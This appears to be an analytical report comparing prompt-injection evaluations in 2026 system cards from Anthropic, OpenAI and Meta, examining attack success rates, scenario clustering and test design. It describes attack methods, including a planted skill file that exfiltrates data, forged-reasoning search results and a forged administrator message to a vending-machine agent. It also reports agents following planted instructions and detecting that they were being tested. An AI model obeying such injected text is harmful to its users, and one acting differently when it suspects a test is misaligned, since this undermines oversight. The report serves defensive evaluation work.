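Some small differences in the table are noise. With probes on, attacks on Mythos 5 broke 11 coding scenarios instead of 8, and attacks on Opus 4.8 broke 8 desktop scenarios instead of 7. Probes are unlikely to make a model easier to hijack, so these increases roughly show how much the scenario counts vary between test runs. A gap of two or three scenarios between models deserves little weight. Anthropic makes the same point about Opus 5 on the desktop with thinking off, where one more attempt in 2,800 succeeded with probes on.

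A result for Cowork's browser doesn't cover everything Cowork reads. VentureBeat, a technology news site, describes an attack by PromptArmor in which the user connects Cowork to a folder of confidential files where the attacker has planted a document that looks like a harmless skill. Hidden instructions in the document make the agent send private data out through Anthropic's web address, which the sandbox allows. The attack worked with Claude Opus 4.5, now several generations old. Newer models may well resist it, but the browser test would not show whether they do.

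### From one attempt to 200

In the February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6 on a graphical desktop, successful attacks were spread unevenly across scenarios. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt, as VentureBeat reported, and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. With safeguards, the success rate within 200 attempts was 57.1%.

If every attempt had the same 17.8% chance of success in every scenario, the chance of at least one success would be 98% after 20 attempts and indistinguishable from 100% in any test after 200. The reported 78.6% is much lower. It matches 11 broken scenarios out of 14, and the 57.1% matches 8 out of 14. The later desktop tests also have 14 scenarios, so these percentages are very probably the share of scenarios broken.

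All 200 attempts therefore failed in three of the 14 scenarios. If the first-attempt success rate in those three was zero, the rate in the other 11 was 17.8% × 14/11, or about 22.7%. A single hostile page posed a serious risk to users whose work resembled one of those 11 scenarios, and a much smaller risk to users whose work resembled one of the other three. The smaller risk may not be zero, because even with independent attempts, 200 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 1.5% per attempt.

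The error is just as large in the other direction. Using the formula to work back from 78.6% to a single attempt gives 0.77%, but the true figure was 23 times higher.

The Opus 5 results illustrate the same point at much lower rates. Without safeguards and with thinking on, attacks succeeded in 0.56% of coding attempts and 0.54% of desktop attempts, but the successes were distributed differently. The coding attacks succeeded about 45 times, across 13 of 40 scenarios. All of the desktop successes, about 15, came from one scenario, where 7.5% of attempts worked. Shade made 2,600 attempts in the other 13 desktop scenarios and never succeeded.

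| Test of Opus 5, safeguards off | Success per attempt | Broken scenarios if all attempts were alike | Broken scenarios in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 200 attempts | 0.56% | 27 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| Desktop, 200 attempts | 0.54% | 9 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Browser, 10 attempts | 3.70% | 41 of 129 | 11 of 129 |

If one kind of desktop task accounts for every failure, a company could keep its agent away from that task or require approval for it. The card doesn't describe the scenario in which the agent failed, perhaps to avoid helping attackers. Even a general label, such as "sending files" or "changing account settings", would help customers more than a more precise figure.

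The desktop test has only 14 scenarios, so each accounts for about seven percentage points. The test is useful for showing that failures cluster, but it is too small to show how common the vulnerable kind of task is in real work.

### Changes during 2026

On the desktop, the number of broken scenarios fell from an apparent 11 of 14 for Opus 4.6 in February to 7 for Opus 4.8 in May and 1 for Opus 5 in July. The share of attack attempts that succeeded fell from 17.8% to 7.14% and then 0.54%. This is a large improvement even if Anthropic changed some of the scenarios between tests.

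The coding results show why not every such series should be read as a trend. Opus 4.6 had a 0% attack success rate in coding, according to VentureBeat, whereas the Opus 5 card gives 7.03% for the newer Opus 4.8. The newer model may be more vulnerable, but a stronger attacker or harder scenarios could also explain the rise. Only figures from the same version of the test can separate these explanations, so the four-model comparison in the July card is more useful than a comparison of figures from different cards.

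VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's May card for Opus 4.8, reported that the browser rate without safeguards fell with each generation, from 50.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.5% for Opus 4.8. Mythos Preview, which was not on general sale, had the lowest rate, 5.9%. The July card gives 29.7% for Mythos 5 and the same 31.5% for Opus 4.8, which suggests that the test had not changed. If so, Mythos 5 was about five times as vulnerable as Mythos Preview, while Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 improved sharply.

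Results with safeguards have changed even for the same model. In May, browser attacks on Opus 4.8 with safeguards succeeded in 0.5% of attempts with thinking on and in none with thinking off. By July, with auto mode, both rates were 0.08%. The drop with thinking on probably came from changes to the safeguards, since the model was the same. The rise with thinking off reflects one successful attempt. A developer can update its filters without releasing a new model, so a result with safeguards describes the product at a particular date.

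Fable 5.1 matched or improved on Fable 5 in each of Anthropic's injection evaluations. Those evaluations include the product's fallback to Opus 4.8 for requests that look dangerous. Including the fallback is right because Opus 4.8 is much easier to hijack than the newer models on some surfaces. An attacker might try to trigger the fallback by filling a web page with text that resembles a request for a weapon.

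Cheaper models seem to be improving too. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports progress for Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October. This matters because companies often use budget models for repetitive jobs such as sorting incoming email, where an agent reads a lot of text from strangers.

### Does the user speak again?

Anthropic does not say whether anyone answers the agent during these tests, but the wording suggests that nobody does. The Opus 5 card defines an injection as an instruction "hidden in tool results that an agent processes during a task". In the Fable 5.1 card's example, "the user asks the agent to summarize their inbox" and plays no further part. The agent then reads a planted email and forwards the user's messages. The July descriptions of the coding, desktop and browser tests mention scenarios, attempts and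 an automatic checker, but no simulated user or reply.

The tests that the cards call multi-turn have a different purpose, because the attacker in them is the user. For the election-integrity suite in the July card, Anthropic wrote twelve scenarios in which a simulated user pushes step by step towards something harmful, such as code for cloning an official's voice. It ran each scenario ten times, and Opus 5 responded appropriately in 91% of the 120 conversations. Anthropic also summarises multi-turn results for Claude Opus 5.5, which improved in conversations about biological weapons and got worse in those about surveillance and influence operations.

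A similarly easy-to-misread test in the July card measures whether Claude Code will help malicious users. It consists of 61 malicious requests, such as requests for malware, and 61 legitimate or dual-use security requests, each run ten times with Claude Code's usual tools. Opus 5 refused 89% of the malicious requests. The test includes no attacks on legitimate users, so it doesn't measure prompt-injection robustness.

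Anthropic has one agent test in which the user can return with new instructions. It simulates a covert influence campaign in which the model runs social media accounts for several weeks, and the operator may change the objective partway through. The agent can also read replies to its posts, so it receives both text from strangers and a second message from the operator, a combination missing from the injection tests. But the operator is malicious, and the test measures how well the model can run the campaign. For an injection test, Anthropic would need an honest operator, a harmless campaign and a hostile instruction in one of the replies.

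The alignment chapters, which cover the model's own conduct, contain some evidence about conversation. Anthropic found that Opus 5's character drifts less over long interactions than that of earlier models. It also found that Mythos 5.1, the twin of Fable 5.1, accepts "unverifiable claims of authorization" somewhat more readily than Opus 5. This matters for injection because a planted reply could easily include "the user has already approved this". But the finding is a tendency observed in an audit, not an attack success rate, and it doesn't show how the model would weigh such a claim against the rest of a task.

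The July card therefore has no result for an attack in the answer to a clarification question, or for one that stays in a long Claude Code session while an honest user keeps working. Anthropic's usage study found that Claude Code often stops to ask the user a question, so these are ordinary situations. The closest outside evidence, the clarification experiment by Sehwag and colleagues, covers only the older Opus 4.7.

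### Text that the user pastes in

Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5, published on September 22, reports that the model did well on the injection tests but was more likely than previous models to follow malicious instructions in text that users paste into their own prompts. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) traces this finding to section 6.5.1 of the card, where Anthropic describes the behaviour as a regression from Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The paper found no percentage or description of the test set.

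Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. This is consistent with the card only if "prompt injection" means instructions in tool results, as in the July definition. But if the removal firm's email makes the assistant forward the inbox, the damage to the user is the same whether the assistant fetched the email or the user pasted it in.

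The two cases differ more for the model. Digital Matters points out that no label in a user message separates the request from the material to process, so the model has to distinguish them by the words alone. As with replies to clarification questions, a useful test would also include instructions that the user does want followed, such as a colleague's list of corrections.

The regression may also matter when an agent asks a clarifying question and the user answers by copying from a document that a stranger has edited. If the product delivers that answer as an ordinary user message, the stranger's text arrives by the route on which Opus 5.5 got worse. All the improved scores are for the other route. Opus 4.7 showed a similar contrast between the two routes in the clarification experiment.

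Anthropic deserves credit for putting the regression in the card's executive summary, directly after the favourable results. *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, its guide for developers, lists the handling of pasted text among the behaviours developers can address through their prompts or harness. Two products built on the same model may therefore handle a pasted email differently, and a test of the model alone would not show the difference.

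## What OpenAI reports

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated November 17, covers its current flagship models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, goes through the seven points in the card's safety overview, none of which concerns prompt injection. In one of them, OpenAI reports that jailbreak resistance got worse and that it adjusted how both models handle high-risk requests. In September, OpenAI's overview for GPT-6 Astra had described that model as "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol. The jailbreak regression is a reason not to assume that GPT-6.2 kept GPT-6 Astra's injection scores, though the omission of prompt injection from the newer overview isn't evidence of a decline.

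The September card describes OpenAI's injection tests in some detail. Its appendix on dots, the company's always-on agents, contains the closest thing OpenAI has published to an injection test of a long-running agent. Most of these tests use a model called GPT-Red as the attacker.

### How GPT-Red learns to attack

Human red-teamers can't write attacks in the volume that training requires, so OpenAI trained a model to write them. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe the method as self-play, in which an attacker and a group of defenders improve by competing. They started from GPT-5.5 and used reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards. A round of training goes like this:

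1. The system picks a task, a set of files and one of the defenders.
2. It picks a place for the attack, usually the result of a tool call, and a goal, such as making the agent post a secret key to an outside address.
3. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, sees what the defender did and revises the draft. It can repeat this many times.
4. GPT-Red submits a final version. Automatic checks reject versions that break the rules, for example by changing text that a real attacker could not reach.
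5. The defender carries on with its task from the point where the attack appears.
6. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task.

The last rule matters because an agent could resist prompt injection by doing nothing. OpenAI also tested for excessive refusals and found that the training had not reduced the models' ordinary abilities.

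Having many defenders keeps the attacker from relying on a narrow class of attacks, as it often did in early experiments with a single defender. Trying drafts in sequence also helps the attacker. In a separate experiment, a model that could revise its attack after each response succeeded more often than one that made the same number of independent attempts, and its advantage grew with the number of attempts.

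One attack that GPT-Red found is a search result that imitates the defender's private reasoning. The text cites a made-up policy and reasons from it to a command that sends out the user's data. The defender treats this text as its own reasoning and runs the command. Ye and colleagues discovered the same attack independently, and their work on role confusion explains why this can happen. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), a blog post about the model, reports that such attacks worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol.

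OpenAI also reports in the post that GPT-Red broke 84% of scenarios in a copy of the 2025 Gray Swan competition, compared with 13% for human red-teamers, with GPT-5.1 as the defender. OpenAI doesn't say in the post how many tries each side had. Some of GPT-Red's lead may come from practice against the defender, since Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it wrote attacks without access to the defender, and much better when it could test drafts first. They also caution that humans may think of kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

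### An attacker that may not touch the user's words

During injection training, GPT-Red can change one tool result or a few ordinary files. It can make these changes in places such as the body of an email, part of a web page, a calendar entry or an image. Wallace and colleagues restrict GPT-Red to untrusted third-party content, so it never writes the user's answer to a question.

This restriction is reasonable because a model that learned to distrust its user's replies would be a poor assistant, and most hostile text probably arrives through tools. But it means that neither the training nor the test covers attacks in those replies. OpenAI was already using earlier versions of GPT-Red when it trained GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. In the clarification experiment by Sehwag and colleagues, neither model followed an attack in a tool result when the request was complete, but both followed some attacks in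 the reply. This kind of training had evidently not made those models fully robust to attacks in replies. Nobody has published the same comparison for Astra.

GPT-Red has attacked one live agent through conversation. The agent runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, talking with customers in Slack, setting prices and ordering stock. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of the system and a simulation to practise on, then let it attack the real agent. GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals: cutting an expensive item to the minimum price of $0.50, having the agent order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelling another customer's order.

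The attack message contained forged details that made it appear to come from a trusted administrator. It reached the agent the same way legitimate instructions do, so the agent had to judge who sent it, much as an assistant must with a reply in a shared channel. This single case shows that an attack through the conversation can work outside a benchmark, though the target was another company's agent and GPT-Red had practiced the attack beforehand.

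### From 96.23% to 99.79%

OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect injections, compared with 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The attack success rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, an 18-fold reduction. Astra resisted 99.99% of direct injections.

These rates are averages per query to the defender, and GPT-Red queries the defender each time it tries a draft. If GPT-Red made 100 queries per scenario, a rate of 0.21% could mean that it broke as many as 21% of the scenarios once each, or only a few weak ones repeatedly. OpenAI's account of the test doesn't include the number of queries per scenario or the share of scenarios broken.

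This is very probably the test Wallace and colleagues describe, in which GPT-Red attacks each new model in the copied Gray Swan scenarios. They report an attack success rate below 4% for GPT-5.6, which is consistent with the 3.77%. If it is the same test, the interaction is the same as in the original competition, and no user replies to the agent.

Wallace and colleagues ran that test without protections outside the model, so they expect it to overstate a real attacker's chances. The same model did worse against other sets of attacks. They trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of GPT-Red's attacks, then tested it on the stronger half and on material kept out of training, which included some datasets and the whole area of agentic coding. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks in these held-out sets. These attacks were selected for their strength, so the low figures don't describe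 everyday risk either. But the 96.23% average alone doesn't show how much the result depends on which attacks are included.

OpenAI also trains its models against the same attacker it tests them with. On Gray Swan's set, whose attacks came from elsewhere, Astra's attack success rate at 15 attempts was about a third of GPT-5.6 Sol's, a much smaller improvement than the 18-fold one. The two ratios aren't strictly comparable because their units differ, but Astra may have learned GPT-Red's attack patterns, which would explain some of the gap. For its static jailbreak tests, OpenAI used a separate attacker to write half of the prompts and never used that attacker to produce training data. It mentions no such attacker for the injection test.

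The GPT-5.6 family gives another reason for caution. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the results that OpenAI added to that family's card in August:

| Model | GPT-Red's indirect attacks, success rate | Gray Swan's first-quarter set, at least one success in 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
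| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

The three models rank in opposite orders on the two tests. Luna, the smallest and cheapest, did best against GPT-Red and worst against Gray Swan's attacks, which Anthropic ran. The differences in the first column are small and may be noise, but in the second, Sol and Luna differ by more than a factor of two. Someone choosing a model for an email assistant would reach opposite conclusions from the two tests.

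### The cheaper models

The 99.79% score applies only to Astra. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports the result for GPT-6 Sol, which is cheaper than Astra, from OpenAI's October 7 update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). GPT-6 Sol's attack success rate of 2.87% is about a quarter lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's and nearly 14 times Astra's. Against direct injections, GPT-6 Sol matched Astra's score of 99.99%.

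The difference matters because many agents run on the cheaper models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents the newer Sol as the company's "go-to model for everyday work". A customer who reads only the main text of the Astra card could easily assume that the robustness OpenAI measured in another model also applies to a Sol-based agent.

Reasoning effort can also differ between documents. Wallace and colleagues tested every model at roughly high effort. For its August update on the GPT-5.6 models in ChatGPT, OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest settings, because most people use those. Both choices are defensible, but a reader should check the setting before comparing injection scores from different documents.

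### Tests that OpenAI has retired

In the Astra card, OpenAI dropped two older injection tests, "Connectors" and "Search and Function-Calling", because recent models had saturated them, scoring so close to the maximum that the tests no longer distinguished between models.

This clearly applies to the connectors test, on which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1.000 in the June card, according to the AI security company NeuralTrust. NeuralTrust gives its function-calling score as 0.910, so the model may have failed in up to 9% of cases, yet OpenAI retired that test about ten weeks later. OpenAI may still have had good reason to do so. Wallace and colleagues note that mislabelled and ambiguous cases sometimes keep any model from reaching 100%, so 0.910 could be near the practical limit. Astra may also have scored much higher. Its score on the old test would have settled the question and linked the old series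 of results to the new one, but OpenAI didn't publish it.

Such links are scarce. VentureBeat mentions that the GPT-5.2 card used evaluations called Agent JSK and PlugInject, so the test names have changed repeatedly within a year. Replacing easy tests with harder ones is sensible, since a perfect score on an easy test can hide a weakness. The GPT-Red paper provides the best record of progress over several models. Wallace and colleagues ran the same attacker against successive models from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.6 and found that each was more robust than the last.

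### An injection test in the alignment chapter

One of the most informative results on hostile text appears outside the card's injection section. OpenAI gave models a browsing task in an offline environment that contained a stored copy of a message board. The board held messages, apparently from other AI agents, that encouraged the model to disclose private information, promise favours or approve illicit access. The user had asked for none of this. These messages are indirect injections by the definition OpenAI uses elsewhere in the card.

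| Model | Tried to communicate | Followed the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84% | 52% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 26% | 11% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 0% |

The rates are shares of the runs in which the model found the board. OpenAI repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so the rates don't estimate how often it happens in ordinary use. Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol followed the planted instructions in 52% of these runs, while only 3.77% of GPT-Red's attacks succeeded against it. A model that usually resists commands in search results may be much more likely to follow instructions that appear to come from a colleague, even if a stranger posted them on a message board.

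Astra improved substantially on both tests. However, the board's messages were written in advance, and OpenAI describes no live replies. A real outside agent could reply to Astra and keep trying to persuade it, which could matter because Astra tried to make contact in 27% of runs.

### Dots and 16,600 hostile emails

A dot has its own cloud computer and browser and uses the accounts its owner connects. It handles recurring work, follows up by chat, text message, email and Slack, and often passes jobs to other agents. Since it works without waiting for each request, it reads more unsolicited text than an assistant a user opens for one job. OpenAI therefore ran two automated injection tests on dots with an internal version of GPT-Red. The attacker knew the task, the tools and the rules for when a dot should ask for approval, and it could use realistic sender names. It tried to make the dot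 disclose private information, forward mail or divert payments.

In the bulk test, each run delivered 500 simulated emails, of which 334 were harmless and 166 were attacks. OpenAI completed 100 valid runs, with 16,600 attack emails in total, and recorded no successful attacks.

In the iterative test, GPT-Red repeatedly revised a single email after seeing how the dot had responded and which tools it had called. Each version went to a fresh copy of the dot that had not seen the earlier ones. GPT-Red made 2,638 valid attempts across 100 such chains of revisions, about 26 per chain, and again none succeeded.

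The strength of these zeros depends on what counts as an independent trial:

| Test | Unit | Number of units | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk | Run | 100 | About 3% |
| Bulk | Hostile email | 16,600 | About 0.02% |
| Iterative | Chain | 100 | About 3% |
| Iterative | Attempt | 2,638 | About 0.11% |

The bounds per email and per attempt hold only if the emails or attempts are independent, which they probably aren't. All 166 attacks in a run target the same dot with the same history, and all the attempts in a chain are versions of one email. The 3% bounds are safer, but they still assume that the runs differ enough to count separately. OpenAI doesn't say how many different users, mailboxes or tasks the 100 runs covered.

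A bound of 3% per run is more reassuring than it sounds, because each run contains 166 attacks. Someone who receives one well-made attack a week would take more than three years to receive that many. If future attacks resemble GPT-Red's and arrive under similar conditions, the bulk result is compatible with a chance of up to about 3% that at least one would succeed in that time.

The conditions in the bulk test were unusual, though, because a third of the mail was hostile. A dot that has just read dozens of attempted frauds may treat the next email with more suspicion than it would in a normal mailbox. An early failed attack could also have the opposite effect by making a later one look familiar. The iterative test removes both effects by starting afresh each time. The two tests therefore complement each other, and few published injection tests cover both a crowded history and a persistent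 attacker.

Neither result measures how useful the dot was while it resisted attacks. The bulk test included 33,400 harmless emails, but OpenAI doesn't report how often the dot handled them correctly or mistook them for attacks.

### When a dot asks its user

In the runs that OpenAI inspected, dots commonly flagged a suspicious request for review, held back the risky action and told or asked the user. The test should then continue with the user's reply, but OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone replied, what they said or what the dot did next.

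Suppose the removal firm in the office-move example emails new bank details, and the dot asks whether to pay the invoice into the new account. If nobody answers, the run shows only that the dot stopped. If a simulated user refuses, the user gets some of the credit for preventing the payment. If the user approves, the dot pays the attacker, but the payment may not be one of the "unauthorized actions" OpenAI set out to count, because the user approved it.

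The zeros are consistent with all three. They are strong evidence that GPT-Red could not get a dot to act on a hostile email without involving the user, but they don't show how likely an attack is to succeed once the dot has brought the user in. The attacker may then succeed by fooling the user or getting text into the reply.

### What the human testers found

OpenAI also had its own staff and outside specialists attack dots. The attackers worked in realistic workspaces filled with synthetic data, across email, calendars, shopping and business tasks. They often impersonated coworkers or posed as services, such as a marketplace website or another automated agent.

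OpenAI reports that dots resisted hidden instructions and attacks in attachments, and generally did not send data to outside domains. Several testers tried to move data from an openai.com address to a Gmail address or to add outsiders to internal meetings, and all of these attempts failed. But testers found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive disclosures and when they asked for confirmation. OpenAI then changed the confirmation rules, which fixed the problems in the subset of scenarios it retested, including ones in which the user had told the dot never to ask permission.

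Some vulnerabilities remained at launch. OpenAI considered the launch appropriate because the remaining attacks usually needed a lot of preparation, were often hard to reproduce, and relied on either very permissive user instructions or advanced techniques across several surfaces. The argument about preparation is persuasive for ordinary criminals but less persuasive for attackers targeting a particular company. Permissive instructions are also not rare, since part of the appeal of an always-on agent is that its owner can give it a broad job, such as "deal with my inbox while I'm away", and leave.

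OpenAI doesn't say how many testers took part in this exercise, how many scenarios they attacked or how many attacks worked. GPT-Red recorded no successes in 19,238 hostile emails and attempts, but the human testers did succeed. Their success doesn't show that GPT-Red is a weak attacker, because they could also use routes other than email and combine them. It does show that a zero for email attacks doesn't rule out successful attacks by other routes.

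### Long-running work without an attacker

Several other tests of dots examine long-running work. In one, each episode is a chain of tasks in a single persistent environment, with a first task, five or ten related tasks, and then a final task. What the dot is allowed to do often changes between tasks without the user saying so, and the dot has to infer the limits from business records, earlier decisions and common sense.

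OpenAI found no severe breaches but did find moderate ones, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one or editing a shared document without being asked. It flagged 8.6% of samples with five tasks in between and 19.7% with ten.

More tasks give the dot more chances to go wrong, so some increase is unsurprising. If each of the seven tasks in the shorter chain carried the same independent risk, that risk would be about 1.3%, and a chain of twelve would produce a flag 14% of the time. The observed rate of 19.7% is higher, which may mean that a long history makes mistakes more likely. The difference may also be chance, which we can't rule out because OpenAI doesn't give the number of samples for this result. Letting the dot reason for longer lowered the rate in the longer chains.

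No attacker takes part in this test, so 19.7% is not an attack success rate. The result still matters for injection because a dot that carries a client's address from one job into another might also carry over an instruction from a stranger's email. OpenAI could test this by planting one of GPT-Red's emails in the first task and comparing the later tasks with those in a chain without the email. That would be close to the missing case identified earlier, in which an honest user makes new requests while an old injection is still in the agent's history.

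Two smaller tests come near the same question:

- Permissions that change midway. In 49 episodes, something in the environment changed during the task, such as the withdrawal of a permission. Dots responded properly in 45, including all 17 in which the change was explicit. An injection could imitate such a change by announcing that the dot now has wider powers, but OpenAI doesn't describe any forged announcements.
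- Misleading notifications. An automatic system generated notifications that nudged dots towards unsupported conclusions or inappropriate actions. OpenAI saw no misaligned behaviour in 151 tasks, which gives an upper bound of about 2%. This is nearly an injection test, except that no attacker revised the notifications after seeing the dot's response.

### The tests on the seven lines

| Line | GPT-Red's indirect test | Dots, bulk | Dots, iterative | Dots, human testers |
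|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Not stated; probably single-shot tool use with a scripted history | Persistent work through 500 emails; whether the user answers is not stated | A fresh start for each attempt; whether the user answers is not stated | Not stated; covers broad and permissive requests |
| Channel | Third-party content | Emails | Emails | Emails, attachments, websites, and messages from supposed coworkers and agents |
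| Attacker | GPT-Red, adaptive | GPT-Red, with knowledge of the task and rules; whether it adapts during a run is not stated | GPT-Red, adaptive, with the same knowledge | Specialists acting as real adversaries |
| Surface | Simulated tools | Dots with simulated email | Dots with simulated email | Dots in realistic workspaces |
| Safeguards | Not stated for Astra; off in the GPT-Red paper | Confirmation rules on; others not stated | Confirmation rules on; others not stated | Confirmation rules on, and revised during testing; others not stated |
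| Unit and attempt budget | Per query; queries per scenario not stated | 100 runs with 166 attacks each | 2,638 attempts in 100 chains | Not stated |
| Success rule | Not stated | An unauthorised action; treatment of questions not stated | An unauthorised action; treatment of questions not stated | A disclosure or an action beyond the user's instructions |

OpenAI gives more detail about the attacker, GPT-Red, than about the user. It reports what GPT-Red could see, what it could change and how often it tried, but not whether the targeted user sent any messages.

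### Methods that OpenAI already uses elsewhere

The same card includes interactive tests for other risks. For jailbreaks, OpenAI uses attackers that probe the model, read its answers and change strategy over several turns. When an attacker has n attempts, the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n. Applied to prompt injections, this rule would show how often a persistent attacker eventually succeeds, which the reported per-query average does not.

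To evaluate mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, OpenAI has a language model play the user in long conversations, adapting to the assistant's replies. OpenAI says some problems emerge only in long exchanges and a fixed dialogue would miss them. The same reasoning applies to an agent that reads a stranger's email in the morning and asks its owner a question about it in the afternoon.

In some of GPT-Red's training, Wallace and colleagues already let it build up an attack over several turns with the defender. Their jailbreak scenarios include conversations that start with harmless troubleshooting and drift towards malware. OpenAI therefore has an attacker, a simulated user and an agent that asks questions. Combining them would take some work, because its simulated users push the assistant towards unsafe answers. The victim of an injection wants an ordinary job done, so the simulator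 would have to answer a dot's questions as such a person would, sometimes approving things too quickly.

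## What Google, Meta and other developers report

In June 2026, VentureBeat compared the injection disclosures of four developers and found that Google and Meta had disclosed little. Google claimed in its launch material for Gemini 3 that the model had stronger resistance to prompt injection, but gave no number, and its separate safety-framework report included no injection test. According to VentureBeat, Meta had no system card for a closed model and had tested only the protective software it offers alongside its open models.

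The finding about Meta was already out of date, and Meta has published more since. The situation for Google's newer models is less clear. A developer whose card has no injection figure may have published one elsewhere, tested without publishing, or not tested at all. It is hard for outsiders to establish that a developer did no testing, because results may appear in a research paper or product post that few readers of the card see.

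### Meta's three injection tests

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated April 28, gives single-attempt figures of 11.7% on AgentDojo and 6.7% on attacks from Gray Swan. Meta called them a baseline for the future. The tests assumed that an attacker could exploit tools the user had connected, but Meta AI did not yet work that way. Ten weeks later, Meta opened the next version to outside developers, with support for tools. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) states that the assumption now applies.

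The July report has three injection tests. On AgentDojo, an automated attacker rewrites its text until it succeeds or runs out of attempts. This test covers 949 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's goal. SWE-PI is Meta's own coding benchmark, in which text planted in a project's files tries to make the agent send out a secret key. It has a simple part, with 21 short tasks run on a bare command line, and a realistic part, with 50 tasks from well-known Python projects run in the open-source harness OpenCode. For the third test, Gray Swan ran its Agent Red Teaming attacks from 2025, not the 2026 sets that Anthropic and OpenAI now cite. The figures are the percentage of cases in which at least one attempt succeeded.

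| Model | AgentDojo, 5 attempts | Simple coding, 5 attempts | Realistic coding, 1 attempt | Realistic coding, 5 attempts | Gray Swan, 1 attempt | Gray Swan, 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 8.3 | 0.1 | 9.6 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 24.2 | 68.2 | 0.3 | 23.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.7 | 2.8 | 51.5 | 97.7 | 0.8 | 30.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.8 | 20.6 | 91.9 | 99.5 | 1.0 | 45.5 |

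Muse Spark 1.1 is a large improvement on its predecessor. Attackers given five attempts succeeded in 33.8% of AgentDojo cases against the older model. Against Muse Spark 1.1, their success rate with five attempts ranges from 0% to 68.2% depending on the test, so a model card that reported only AgentDojo would have given a very different impression.

The location of the attack does not easily explain the gap between the two halves of SWE-PI. The realistic half puts the attack in README.md or in AGENTS.md, which exists to give coding agents instructions. The simple half uses both files too, among seven locations, and no attack on Muse Spark 1.1 succeeded in that half. The harness may be part of the reason, since a full coding tool can load AGENTS.md as standing instructions, while a bare command line would show it as an ordinary file. Longer and messier tasks may also matter. Claude Opus 4.8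 resisted most of these attacks and still completed more of the coding tasks under attack than any of the other models tested, so its robustness did not come from doing less work.

The Gray Swan result for Muse Spark 1.1 also differs from the clustered failures in Anthropic's desktop test. If every target carried the same 0.3% risk per attempt, 100 attempts would break about 26% of them, or between 22% and 30% allowing for rounding. The reported 23.8% is in that range, so the weakness seems to be spread thinly over many targets. A company could not avoid such a weakness by keeping the agent away from one kind of task.

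Meta ran all three tests without protections outside the model. It concludes that the model's own resistance is not enough for agents, and recommends strict lists of permitted tools, isolated workspaces and filters on outgoing data. AgentDojo is single-shot, and the other two tests probably are too, since Meta describes no later message from the user in either.

### A user who answers, in another chapter

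Meta includes a test with hostile content and a user who replies, SAVE-Bench, in its chapter on model behaviour. The test gives a coding agent a task in which the workspace may contain vulnerabilities or malicious content, the instruction may be vague or reckless, or both. In 107 cases the user speaks once. In another 23, which Meta built with Scale AI, the agent can ask a simulated user for clarification. A language model scores whether the agent avoided harmful actions and whether it told the user about the danger.

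Muse Spark 1.1 scored 90.7% in the first group and 35.3% in the second. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 85.9% to 26.3%, and the other two models also fell. The tasks changed along with the interaction, and 23 is a small sample, so these results don't establish that conversation makes agents less safe. The score also combines planted attacks with ordinary hazards and deducts points for silence, so it can't be converted into an attack success rate. Meta could provide much of the missing test by reporting the cases with malicious content separately and running them with and without the simulated user.

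The models differed mainly in how often they noticed a risk. Muse Spark 1.1 flagged the hazard in 90% of runs, and the weakest model in as few as 14%. An agent that doesn't notice a planted instruction has no reason to ask its user about it. When models did recognise a risk, they nearly always held back from the harmful action. Muse Spark 1.1 did so 98% of the time, and the others between 87% and 100%.

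Meta also discloses a bug in an early version of the test, which put one of the test's own housekeeping commands into the prompt. The agents treated the command as suspicious, read the script behind it and found details of the evaluation. In about 30% of cases, they showed awareness of being tested. After the fix, Muse Spark 1.1 expressed suspicion that it was being tested in 6 of 321 runs. This matters for any injection score because an agent that suspects a test may be more cautious than it would be in a real mailbox.

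### The Muse agent

The July figures predate Meta's main interactive product. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, expected the September update, Muse Spark 1.3, to help with personal agents (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues*, 2026). The Muse agent now manages people's accounts. According to the Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi (2026), it works in an isolated cloud computer and uses placeholders instead of real passwords and card numbers. A second agent, Sentinel, monitors its external traffic, and the user approves sensitive actions.

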